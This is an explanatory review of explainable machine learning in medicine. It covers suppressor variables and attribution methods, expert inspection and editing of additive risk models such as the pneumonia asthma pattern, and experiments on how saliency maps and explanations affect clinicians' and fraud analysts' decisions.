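Zhong and colleagues' approach lets an analyst test whether the data require a particular detail in a plot. In a model that predicts diabetes in 768 women, the curve for blood pressure jumped at around 60. They searched the set of good models for one whose curve falls steadily instead, and found it in 0.04 seconds. The data therefore don't require the jump, at least at its original size. When they asked for a curve that was completely flat across the jump, no model in the set matched, and the closest one kept a small step. Blood glucose was the most important feature in all the good models.

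The models in such a set are about equally accurate. For MIMIC-II, the best-fitting model had an AUC of 0.803 on new patients, and those sampled from the set averaged 0.802. But the share of models that show a certain detail isn't the probability that the detail is real. The count of 7,012 models with a downward jump depends on where the researchers set the limit for a good fit and how they drew the sample. A detail that appears in every good model can still be an artefact, as a dip from 60% of the patients would be.

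### Suppressor variables

A feature can also have a steep and perfectly stable curve without being related to the outcome. Suppose that y is +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, in equal numbers, and that a disturbance d, which has nothing to do with the disease, affects both of the model's features:

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

The best model is y = x₁ − x₂, which removes the disturbance and is always right. If d is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a model that uses only x₁ is right for 84% of patients. A model that uses only x₂ can do no better than guessing, because d is independent of y. Features like x₂ are called suppressor variables because the model uses them to suppress noise in another feature.

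The pictures give x₂ as much weight as x₁. The gradient of x₁ − x₂ is (1, −1). With the average patient as the baseline, the attributions are x₁ and −x₂. The partial dependence curve for x₂ averages the prediction over everyone's x₁, which gives:

PD(x₂) = average of x₁ − x₂ = −x₂

This is a straight line, just as steep as the one for x₁. An accumulated local effects plot has the same slope, and so does the shape function if the model is additive. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same example to warn against reading a model's weights as the importance of its features.

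*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical case, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model has to take age into account to recognize an unusual value. With invented numbers, suppose a healthy person's pressure is 100 plus half their age, and the disease adds 20. A pressure of 140 is then 20 too high for a 40-year-old but normal for an 80-year-old. A good model would use this score:

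score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

The disease is equally common at every age, but the curve for age slopes steadily downwards. A physician would naturally conclude from it that older people are less likely to have the disease.

If exposure varies between X-rays, a network might correct for this by measuring the brightness of a corner outside the body and subtracting it from the brightness of the lung. A faithful saliency map would highlight the corner, and a radiologist would probably wrongly conclude that the network relies on a shortcut.

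### Which methods highlight the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many methods do in a slightly more general case. Their x₁ is y plus noise with standard deviation s₁, their x₂ is noise with standard deviation s₂, and the correlation between the two noises is c. The best possible model then weights the features in this ratio:

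weight of x₂ / weight of x₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, values from one of their examples, the ratio is −1.01, so the feature that carries no information about the disease gets slightly more weight than the one that does. With other values it can get more than twice as much, so looking only at the top-ranked features does not rule out uninformative ones.

The table shows their results when the noises are correlated.

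| Method | What it measures | Importance of the suppressor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, LIME | The model's weights, or an approximation of them | Not zero |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change from a baseline | Not zero |
| Partial dependence | Average prediction with x₂ set to each value | Not zero |
| SHAP | Average change when the feature arrives | Not zero, whether or not the calculation keeps the links between features |
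| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the input that reverses the decision | Not zero, as the change includes x₂ |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in error when the feature is removed | Not zero |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error when the feature's values are shuffled | Not zero |
| Shapley values of R² (explained variation), separate model for each set of features | Average gain in R² | Not zero |
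| Shapley values of R², one full model | Average share of R² | Zero |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the model's output | Zero |
| Marginal plot | Average prediction for cases that really have this value of x₂ | Zero |
| FIRM | How much the marginal plot varies | Zero |

(The published formula for integrated gradients contains squared feature values. For a linear model, the definition gives the weight times the distance from the baseline. The result is still not zero, so the conclusion holds.)

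Pixel flipping is closely related to the deletion tests for saliency maps. A map scores higher on those tests for highlighting the suppressor, because the model's predictions get worse without it. A map can therefore score high for faithfulness while marking a region unrelated to the disease.

The methods that give zero use how the features occur together in the data. In the simple example, patients with x₂ = 2 have x₁ = 3 if they are sick and x₁ = 1 if they are healthy. Their average x₁ is 2, so their average prediction is 2 − 2 = 0. The average prediction is also 0 at every other value of x₂, so the marginal plot is flat.

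The marginal plot still isn't better in general, because it mixes a feature's effect with those of correlated features. It hides a suppressor that the model uses and can show a slope for a feature that the model doesn't use.

The analysis covers only two features and a linear model without interactions. Wilming and colleagues also expect real suppressors to be at least slightly related to the outcome, which they say makes it unclear how much importance a method should give them. But in an earlier experiment by the same group, with 64 features, most methods also highlighted suppressors. According to *cc-Shapley* (2026), later work has extended the result to additive models.

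### Right about the model, wrong about the disease

Whether these results count as a failure depends on the definition of importance. Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They argue that people often assume such an association when an explanation presents a feature as important, and that if there is none, an expert may form false beliefs about the disease or lose trust in a model that is working perfectly.

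But x₂ does help the model. Without it, the model in the simple example would be right for 84% of patients instead of all of them. A picture that left x₂ out would misdescribe the model, since changing x₂ in the input changes the prediction exactly as the partial dependence curve shows. *cc-Shapley* also points out that variables together can carry information that none of them carries alone. In an extreme case, the product x₁ × x₂ from the previous section, neither feature is associated with the outcome by itself, but together they determine it completely. Neither would be important under Wilming and colleagues' definition, so the definition is wrong for someone who wants to know what the model needs.

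The picture describes the model correctly, but reading it as a list of signs of disease is a mistake. The suppressor, x₂, is informative only together with x₁. Among patients with an x₁ of 2, those with an x₂ of 1 are sick and those with an x₂ of 3 are healthy. Physicians already reason this way when they worry more about a blood pressure of 140 in a younger patient.

An analyst can show the difference by plotting the observed share of sick patients at each value of the feature next to the model's curve. In the age example, the model's curve would fall while the observed share stayed flat, apart from chance variation. For images, Sourget and colleagues' test of covering the clinically relevant area can help. A shortcut outside that area still lets a network do better than guessing, but a suppressor alone doesn't, because the signal it would correct is covered.

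A suppressor may be harmless at one hospital and cause errors at another. The subtraction works only if the same disturbance affects both features. If x₂ varied just as much at a new hospital but independently of the noise in x₁, subtracting x₂ would add noise. The model would then be right for 76% of patients, compared with 84% if it ignored x₂.

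## What experts find when they inspect a whole model

An expert who studies a model before anyone uses it has time to investigate an odd curve by looking up the patients behind it, asking colleagues, or retraining the model on different data. Caruana (2017), a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, argued in a talk that this inspection is essential. In his view, even a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95 isn't safe to use unless a human expert can understand and edit it.

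### The asthma rule

Caruana's main example comes from a mid-1990s project that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight.

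Another method produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the pattern was in the data. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used a model with this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent people with asthma home, without the care that had kept their death rate low.

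The project's researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, where they could find the weight for asthma and change it by hand.

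For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pairwise terms on one of the project's datasets. The dataset has 46 features and covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. On 4,352 test patients, the model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The plot for asthma again showed a lower risk. The researchers proposed either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

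Caruana and colleagues knew to look for the asthma pattern because the readable rules had revealed it about 20 years earlier. The plots also showed two similar patterns that the original project had missed. The model predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and wanted further investigation before anyone removed the terms.

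### Whether treatment explains the pattern

Caruana and colleagues state the treatment explanation as fact, without comparing asthma patients who went to intensive care with similar patients who did not. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) are more cautious and write that researchers "suspect" earlier care is the reason.

Another possible explanation is that doctors admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia, out of caution, and the data include only hospital inpatients. Suppose half of pneumonia patients, with or without asthma, have a mild case with a 4% risk of death, and half have a severe case with a 16% risk. Suppose also that neither asthma nor treatment affects these risks. If hospitals admit everyone with asthma but only the severe cases among other people, 10% of the admitted asthma patients die, compared with 16% of the others. The model can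 adjust for severity only as far as its 46 features capture it.

Asthma doesn't protect patients under either explanation, but the correction to the model depends on which one is true. If the apparent protection comes from milder cases, the asthma term should be about zero. If it comes from treatment, people with asthma would be at higher risk without that treatment, so the term should be positive.

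Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, returned to the pneumonia data. In their model, the odds of death are over 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. For a patient with the average risk of 10.9%, asthma would lower the prediction to 8.9%. Lengerich and colleagues attribute all three patterns to treatment and note that different types of model give the same result. That agreement makes it unlikely that the algorithm created the patterns, but it can't show whether the patients had better treatment or milder pneumonia.

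### Drops in risk at round numbers

Treatment could also affect a curve at particular values. In the intensive-care model of Agarwal and colleagues, risk drops slightly at systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Treatment is the proposed explanation, although the algorithm may have produced at least some of these drops.

An example with invented numbers shows how the treatment explanation would work. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose the risk without treatment is 5% at a creatinine level of 1 mg/dL and rises by 5 percentage points with each further mg/dL, while the risk with treatment is 12% at every level. If doctors treat everyone at 3.5 or above, the observed risk climbs to 17.5% just below 3.5 and then drops to 12%. The untreated risk passes 12% at a level of 2.4, so treatment would have lowered the risk for patients between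 2.4 and 3.5. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the observed risk forms a rounded peak instead of dropping suddenly.

Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight such cases, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose use of a threshold. They also wrote software that searches real curves for jumps and peaks. To test a jump, it replaces that part of the curve with a straight line and compares how well the two versions fit:

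T = log P(outcomes | curve with the jump) − log P(outcomes | curve with the straight line)

A large positive T means the jump fits the outcomes better. But T could be just as large if the jump came from filled-in missing values, like the dip in the P/F ratio, or from the way staff record data. Coma scores, for example, run from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15, and *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality in the ICU* (2024) reports that staff sometimes enter 3 or 15 for heavily sedated patients whose score they can't determine. This could make a curve jump at either end of the scale for reasons unrelated to any treatment threshold.

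The simulations don't establish the cause either. They show that treatment can produce jumps, plateaus and peaks, so it could explain almost any surprising shape.

Treatment records are better evidence. Lengerich and colleagues compared three versions of the MIMIC intensive-care data, which span about three decades at one hospital system. In the newest version, MIMIC-IV, with 76,540 hospitalizations, they checked how treatment changed along two of the curves:

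- **Sodium.** The risk of death rises when blood sodium goes above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, but it falls again from 150. Above 155, it is lower than at 145. The fall in risk coincides with greater use of water and electrolyte replacement.
- **Creatinine.** The risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and falls sharply at very high levels. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rises sharply at 3 and again at 6.

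This is a stronger test than asking whether the story sounds plausible, because the treatment records could have contradicted the story. The match is only partial for creatinine, since risk peaks just above the level where dialysis first becomes more common. Doctors also tend to give more treatment to patients with worse values, so treatment would increase along the curve even if it didn't save lives.

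Patients with very high creatinine may also differ from the rest. People on long-term dialysis often have high levels all the time, and may enter intensive care for a less dangerous reason. If so, giving dialysis to patients with moderately high creatinine wouldn't lower their risk to that of patients with very high creatinine. Doctors gave Agarwal and colleagues a similar reason for a curve in which AIDS lowered the risk of death. AIDS is relatively treatable, so patients in intensive care because of it are probably safer than those there for other reasons.

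Lengerich and colleagues also report that jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 have become smoother over the years, which they read as a sign of better care. But MIMIC-IV has about three times as many hospitalizations as MIMIC-II, and a larger sample would make the curve smoother anyway. They acknowledge that proving a causal link between thresholds and outcomes will take prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time.

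They did not test whether treatment explains the drops at 175, 200 and 225. An analyst could do so by plotting the share of patients who received blood-pressure drugs at each pressure. If treatment explains the drops, that share should jump at the same three values.

Reading a better treatment threshold off such a curve is also risky. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* warns that published "optimal" thresholds often reflect little more than the middle of the group the researchers studied.

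### Faults that a count can confirm

Experts can confirm faults in the data much more easily than treatment effects, because the evidence is in the dataset itself. For example, the pneumonia model's curve is flat across normal heart rates, a range for which the data contain no recorded values. Caruana and colleagues had found this gap by 2015 from the curve's odd shape, although Chen and colleagues later wrote that previous users of the data had missed it.

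An outside event can also confirm a pattern. Liu and Mazumder plotted daily car accidents in New York City over 12 years. A stepwise curve showed a sudden change in early 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began, while a smooth curve hid it.

### Editing a curve

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program for editing the curves of an additive model by hand. Users can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, flatten it to match the value next to it, or remove the feature's effect. Another tool changes the selected part as little as possible so that it only rises or only falls. After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which groups of patients the edit affects. It also keeps a history of edits so users can undo them.

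A physician on the team used the program on a model trained with data from 26,564 children. The model predicted which of them would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These were some of the edits:

- The predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of 96°F (35.6°C). There is no physiological reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line.
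- The risk dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician flattened the dip so that these children wouldn't look healthier than they were.
- The risk fell when blood pressure was very low. Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the program had a pressure more than 20 points below normal for their age, and many of these readings were probably errors. The physician raised the risk anyway, preferring false alarms to missed cases.

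The physician kept other details, such as a plateau in the curve for fast breathing. The plateau matched children with mild asthma and similar conditions, who rarely need treatment for sepsis, and a straight line would have erased it.

These edits depend on values as well as medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues say they might edit a model for prostate cancer in the opposite direction, because false alarms do more harm there.

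Seven data scientists tried the program on a model of whether loan applicants would repay. The predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of these five still raised the score for low debt, one to make the trend consistent and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third left the trend as it was, and a fourth would not raise the score without asking finance experts.

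Two participants also said that in their jobs they had to remove counterintuitive patterns from models because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants. Removing these patterns makes a model easier to defend, but not necessarily more accurate.

Editing a feature's curve after training has an advantage over leaving the feature out. Agarwal and colleagues make this point about race in a model that predicts reoffending. If a developer removes race before training, correlated features can take over its effect unseen. If race stays in during training, the developer can see its curve and then set it to zero. This removes only the part of the effect that the software assigned to race, so the developer still has to check the correlated features.

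### Whether edited models do better

The feedback that guided the physicians' edits came from 5,000 training cases, so it doesn't show how the edited models would perform on new patients. The pneumonia model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, and the team raised their risk to the level of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

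One of the seven data scientists had used their own automated process to remove small bumps and enforce consistent trends, and reported that this had improved accuracy in deployment. The paper gives no figures for the improvement.

Accuracy on new patients can be a fair test of some edits. If a bump arose by chance, removing it should make predictions for new patients slightly more accurate. But removing the asthma effect should make predictions slightly less accurate as long as hospitals keep treating people with asthma as before, because the pattern still holds. That edit is meant to prevent harm once the model influences who gets treatment. Measuring this would require following patients whose doctors use the edited model.

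Another problem with the sepsis model is that it learned to predict which children received treatment, so a child whom doctors wrongly left untreated counts as healthy in the data. An edit that correctly raised this child's predicted risk would look like a mistake when checked against that data.

### How many oddities are real

Published accounts usually focus on the discoveries, but the appendix by Agarwal and colleagues also lists oddities that they couldn't explain. It describes 16 curves from the intensive-care model, with about ten surprising details:

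| What followed | Surprising details |
| --- | --- |
| A check of the data found the cause | Dip in the P/F ratio curve |
| Doctors thought the pattern was probably correct | Lower risk with AIDS |
| Agarwal and colleagues suggested a cause but reported no check | Drops at high blood pressures, drops at very high bilirubin and urea, bump at age 90 |
| The cause remained open | Higher risk at ages 18 and 19, dips in the bilirubin and carbon dioxide curves, uneven risk at low temperatures |

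The researchers confirmed a cause in the data for only one of the ten. Some of the others may be real, but nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate when most of the answers are unknown.

Experts are also good at thinking of reasons for a curve. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86, then drops after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They suggest that the drop might come from overfitting or from genes that help some people live that long. They warn that such details could also come from correlated or unmeasured features. Wang and colleagues later smoothed out the jump at 86 because it could cause slightly younger patients to miss care, but they did not first establish whether the jump was real.

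Experts pay less attention to a curve with the expected shape. Agarwal and colleagues found that risk fell steadily as coma scores improved, as doctors would expect. If staff had entered wrong scores for some sedated patients, the curve might have looked much the same, and a physician would have had no reason to check.

The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Caruana co-wrote the pneumonia paper, the intensive-care study by Agarwal and colleagues, the paper on GAM Changer and the 2025 study of thresholds. Independent teams could test whole-model inspection by planting faults in some datasets, as Adebayo and colleagues did with shortcuts in images, and leaving others clean. Physicians who didn't know which datasets had faults would inspect the curves, and the researchers could count the faults the physicians found and their false alarms.

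## How the pictures change experts' decisions on single cases

A radiologist with a patient waiting sees one score and one heatmap and may have less than a minute to decide whether to believe them, while an expert inspecting a whole model can spend an afternoon on one odd curve. We need experiments in which experts decide cases to learn what the radiologist will do, because tests without human readers, such as checks of whether a misplaced heatmap indicates an error, can't show this.

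### The comparisons an experiment needs

To isolate the effect of a picture, researchers need to compare experts' decisions in four conditions: unaided, with the model's prediction alone, with the prediction and the picture, and with the prediction and a random picture, such as another patient's heatmap. They also need to split the results by whether the model was right. The table shows invented results for 100 yes-or-no cases, 80 of which the model gets right.

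| Condition | Correct when the model is right (80 cases) | Correct when the model is wrong (20 cases) | Total correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Prediction alone | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Prediction with picture | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Prediction with random picture | 74 | 6 | 80 |

The prediction alone produces a gain of 5 cases, the same as the prediction and picture together, so a study that compared only unaided experts with experts who had both might wrongly credit the picture. The experts with a picture also accepted wrong advice in 14 of 20 cases instead of 10, which the totals don't show. The random picture had the same effect as the real one, so the experts agreed with the model more often because an explanation came with it, not because of what the picture showed.

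Greater agreement can even look like better judgement. Suppose that a picture makes experts agree with the model more often by an amount d, whether the advice is right or wrong, and that the model is right in a share p of the cases. For yes-or-no decisions:

change in accuracy = p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

If p is 0.8 and d is 10 percentage points, accuracy rises by 6 points, even though the picture hasn't helped anyone tell good advice from bad. An informative picture would raise accuracy in both columns of the table.

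Many experiments leave out a condition needed to measure what the explanations add. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anesthesiologists used recorded data to judge the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anesthesiologists did better with a model and its SHAP attributions than unaided. The study didn't test the model without the attributions, so it provides no evidence about what they added.

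### A fixed reading order

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest apparent benefits of a saliency map. Three radiologists each read 912 CT images twice, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors per 912 images to one, and their reading time fell by about 25%.

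The radiologists saw the heatmaps only on the second reading, so anything else that improves a second reading would produce the same result. They had already seen every image, and had probably thought longest about the difficult ones. Familiar images are also faster to read. The number of images matches the size of the study's test set, which had about 38 images from each of only 24 patients. A radiologist who recognized a patient on the second reading could have had help with dozens of images.

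A better design would give half of the radiologists the heatmaps first, or show each radiologist different images with and without heatmaps. A gap of several weeks between readings would reduce the effect of memory but not of practice. A third group could read the images twice without heatmaps to measure the benefit of a second look.

The comparison also can't separate the heatmap's effect from the prediction's, because a bright spot on a scan can reveal that the model found cancer. The study's final model made only 7 errors on its 912 test images, so a radiologist who copied its answers would have been right 99.2% of the time. With so few errors, the experiment could hardly show whether the heatmaps make people accept wrong advice.

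A 2020 test with chess players has a similar limit. Puri and colleagues asked players to solve puzzles with saliency maps computed from a chess engine, and maps from their own method helped more than maps from earlier ones. A strong engine normally finds the solution to a puzzle, so a good map of its choice hints at the right answer. The test shows that players can use such a hint, but not that they would notice when the engine had chosen a bad move.

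### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that situation in medicine in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online experiment. Each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each a cause.

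The first two patients came without a prediction, to measure each clinician's baseline accuracy. The next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. According to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, the ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with heatmaps. These 457 people all completed at least one case. (The larger figure of 572 participants in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* doesn't match the number randomized.)

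The researchers had trained the biased models to make a particular mistake. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told MDedge that the team had considered these explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong.

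| Model | Explanation | Accuracy | Change from the baseline of 73.0% (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | None | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard | Heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | None | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased | Heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine assessments with a biased model, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra wrong answer per person. The drop came mainly from lower specificity, as clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, or about one more correct answer for every five clinicians. This gain was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points).

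Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. This is a little too strong, because at the upper end of the interval for their effect, the heatmaps would have undone almost two thirds of it. The evidence better supports the conclusion that heatmaps did not make the biased models safe, since even the most favourable end of the interval for biased predictions with heatmaps is 4.9 points below the baseline.

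The heatmaps' benefit with the standard model is also uncertain. Clinicians who saw them gained 1.5 points more than those who did not, but the intervals for the two gains overlap widely. The baseline cases always came first, so practice may account for part of both gains, but it can't explain the difference between the groups because both saw the cases in the same order.

The figures give a rough idea of how reliable a model would have to be to improve accuracy overall. If a hospital's cases were a mixture of the two kinds in the experiment, at least 67% would have to be of the standard kind for predictions with heatmaps (9.1 divided by the sum of 9.1 and 4.4), and 80% for predictions without them. Both thresholds come from uncertain estimates, but they show how a model that helps with most patients can still make diagnoses worse on average.

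The participants weren't radiologists, and their median age was 34. According to AuntMinnie, two thirds didn't know that a model could be systematically biased against groups of patients. People with more training might have caught more of the errors. But clinicians on a busy ward may have less time to study a heatmap than these participants, who were answering a survey.

### Advice and explanations that can each be right or wrong

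The biased models' heatmaps were as wrong as their advice, which should have made the errors easy to catch. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested all four combinations of right or wrong advice with a good or bad explanation. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the model's advice alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a text explanation, or with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The advice was right for 70% of the X-rays. The researchers randomized the order of the conditions and told participants that each one used a different model, although all the predictions came from the same network. To encourage careful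 work, they doubled the pay of the best 20% of participants.

Three radiologists had rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained, from 1 to 7. This is not the same as faithfulness. A map can faithfully show that the model used a cloudy patch in the lung, and the radiologists can agree that the patch is relevant to the suggested finding, even though the patient has something else. Kayser and colleagues split the ratings at the midpoint of their distribution and gave a name to each combination:

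| | Higher-rated explanation | Lower-rated explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice right | Convincing (pneumonia, correctly identified with good evidence) | Confusing (aspiration, correctly identified with poor evidence) |
| Advice wrong | Misleading (bleeding in the lung, wrongly suggested with evidence that seems good) | Revealing (a partly collapsed lung, wrongly suggested with poor evidence) |

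Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. A reader who saw only this average would have concluded that explanations make no difference.

When the advice was wrong, participants with text explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with saliency maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants agreed with wrong advice that had a highly rated text explanation 10.1 points more often than with advice that had no explanation. But when the advice was right and the explanation was poor, the same readiness to agree made participants with text 6.6 points more accurate than those with saliency maps.

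Across all cases, participants agreed with the model 67.3% of the time with text explanations and 63.8% with other kinds. At a model accuracy of 70%, this 3.5-point difference corresponds to an accuracy gain of only 1.4 points under the formula for pure persuasion, which is too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

Saliency maps worked less like persuasion, because their effect depended more on what they showed. In the misleading and confusing cases, participants with maps were 4.9 points less accurate than those without an explanation. In the convincing and revealing cases, participants with both a map and text did best, 4.5 points ahead of those with maps alone and 6.3 points ahead of those with no explanation. Maps alone therefore beat no explanation by only about 1.8 points in these cases.

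Comparisons with the no-explanation condition are rougher than the others. That condition had no explanations to rate, so Kayser and colleagues sorted its X-rays by the average rating of the explanations from the other conditions. They also give the benefit of the combination as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another, so its exact size is uncertain.

The finding that maps reduce over-reliance also comes from comparing them with text, so it doesn't show that someone who now uses predictions alone would catch more errors by adding a map. And a hospital can't display only the helpful explanations, because it would first have to know whether the advice is right to tell whether a good-looking map is convincing or misleading.

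These results fit those of Jabbour and colleagues better than they first appear to. The heatmaps of bones were of the revealing kind, but the gain from them was small and uncertain. Kayser and colleagues gave participants many chances to practise and asked them after every X-ray how useful the explanation had been in judging the advice, partly to make them engage with it. A modest benefit under those conditions is compatible with the interval in the earlier experiment.

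The participants' preferences did not reliably indicate what helped them. On average, they ranked text first and saliency maps last, below no explanation. They also believed that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. Maps increased the time per X-ray from 36.0 to 39.6 seconds, whereas time fell by 25% in the CT study. The order of conditions was random in this study, which suggests that familiarity with the images produced much of the saving in the CT study.

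### Maps added to predictions in other specialties

Several other experiments have compared a prediction alone with a prediction and a map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% when they first read the scans unaided, 87.7% when they then saw a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they then saw SmoothGrad maps as well.

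The predictions improved accuracy significantly, but the maps added no significant benefit. The neurosurgeons made 875 decisions in each condition, and adding the maps raised accuracy from 87.7% to 88.5%, a net gain of about seven correct decisions. The review also reports that 31% of the changes prompted by the explanations were wrong. If every change turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, the maps changed only about 18 decisions, roughly 12 or 13 for the better and 5 or 6 for the worse.

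The reading order was fixed, as in the CT study. Here that makes the result more convincing, because the gain with the maps was tiny even though experts were seeing the same scans for the third time, which should have increased it.

In another experiment, 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate when coloured saliency maps accompanied the predictions. The largest such experiment the review mentions involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical values reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand instead of computing them from a model, so a saliency method that misrepresented its model can't have caused the failure.

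Adding detail to an explanation can make it less helpful. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) tested four levels of explanation for breast cancer diagnosis, from a simple display to maps that located the tumour and gave the model's confidence. The study involved 28 clinicians, according to Ud Din and colleagues. Clinicians were considerably more accurate with the model's support than without it, but the most detailed version did worse than the least detailed one on every measure.

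All these experiments took place outside routine care. In a study that Ud Din and colleagues call the only real-time deployment in their review, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

The physicians didn't act on the predictions either, so this result doesn't show that the heatmaps failed. Emergency physicians also have the patient's symptoms, oxygen level and test results, and may already have made up their minds. If nobody follows a tool, it can't cause over-reliance or improve care. Results from one department may not apply elsewhere, and the review also lists a study across three centres, with real or near-real patients, that reported a significant improvement in diagnosis.

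### Charts for fraud analysts

The main evidence on how feature charts affect fraud decisions comes from two experiments with the same three professional analysts, who review online purchases for a large merchant. A random forest (a model built from many decision trees) scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. The merchant's system automatically approves purchases that score below 500 and rejects those above 617, so the analysts mostly review the purchases in between. The model is least certain about these cases, so its score can't help the analysts much.

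*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiment. The analysts decided some cases from the transaction data alone, some from the data and the model's score, and some from the data, the score and a list of attributions. The attributions came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which follows a case through the decision trees and credits each feature with the changes in the prediction at the splits that use it.

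The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. The score made them faster but much less accurate. All three kinds of attribution raised accuracy above the level with the score alone, but not to the level with the data alone. The attributions therefore seem to be a partial remedy for a problem the score created, though they would have looked like a success if the study had not included the data-only condition.

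Amarasinghe and colleagues, including several members of the first team, then repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new transactions. They had come to doubt two simplifications in the original. First, half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the transactions reviewed in practice.

An example with invented numbers shows why the share matters. Suppose attributions make analysts more suspicious, so they catch 75% of frauds instead of 60% but also block 26% of legitimate purchases instead of 20%.

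| Share of fraud | Accuracy without attributions | Accuracy with attributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| 15% | 77.0% | 74.2% |

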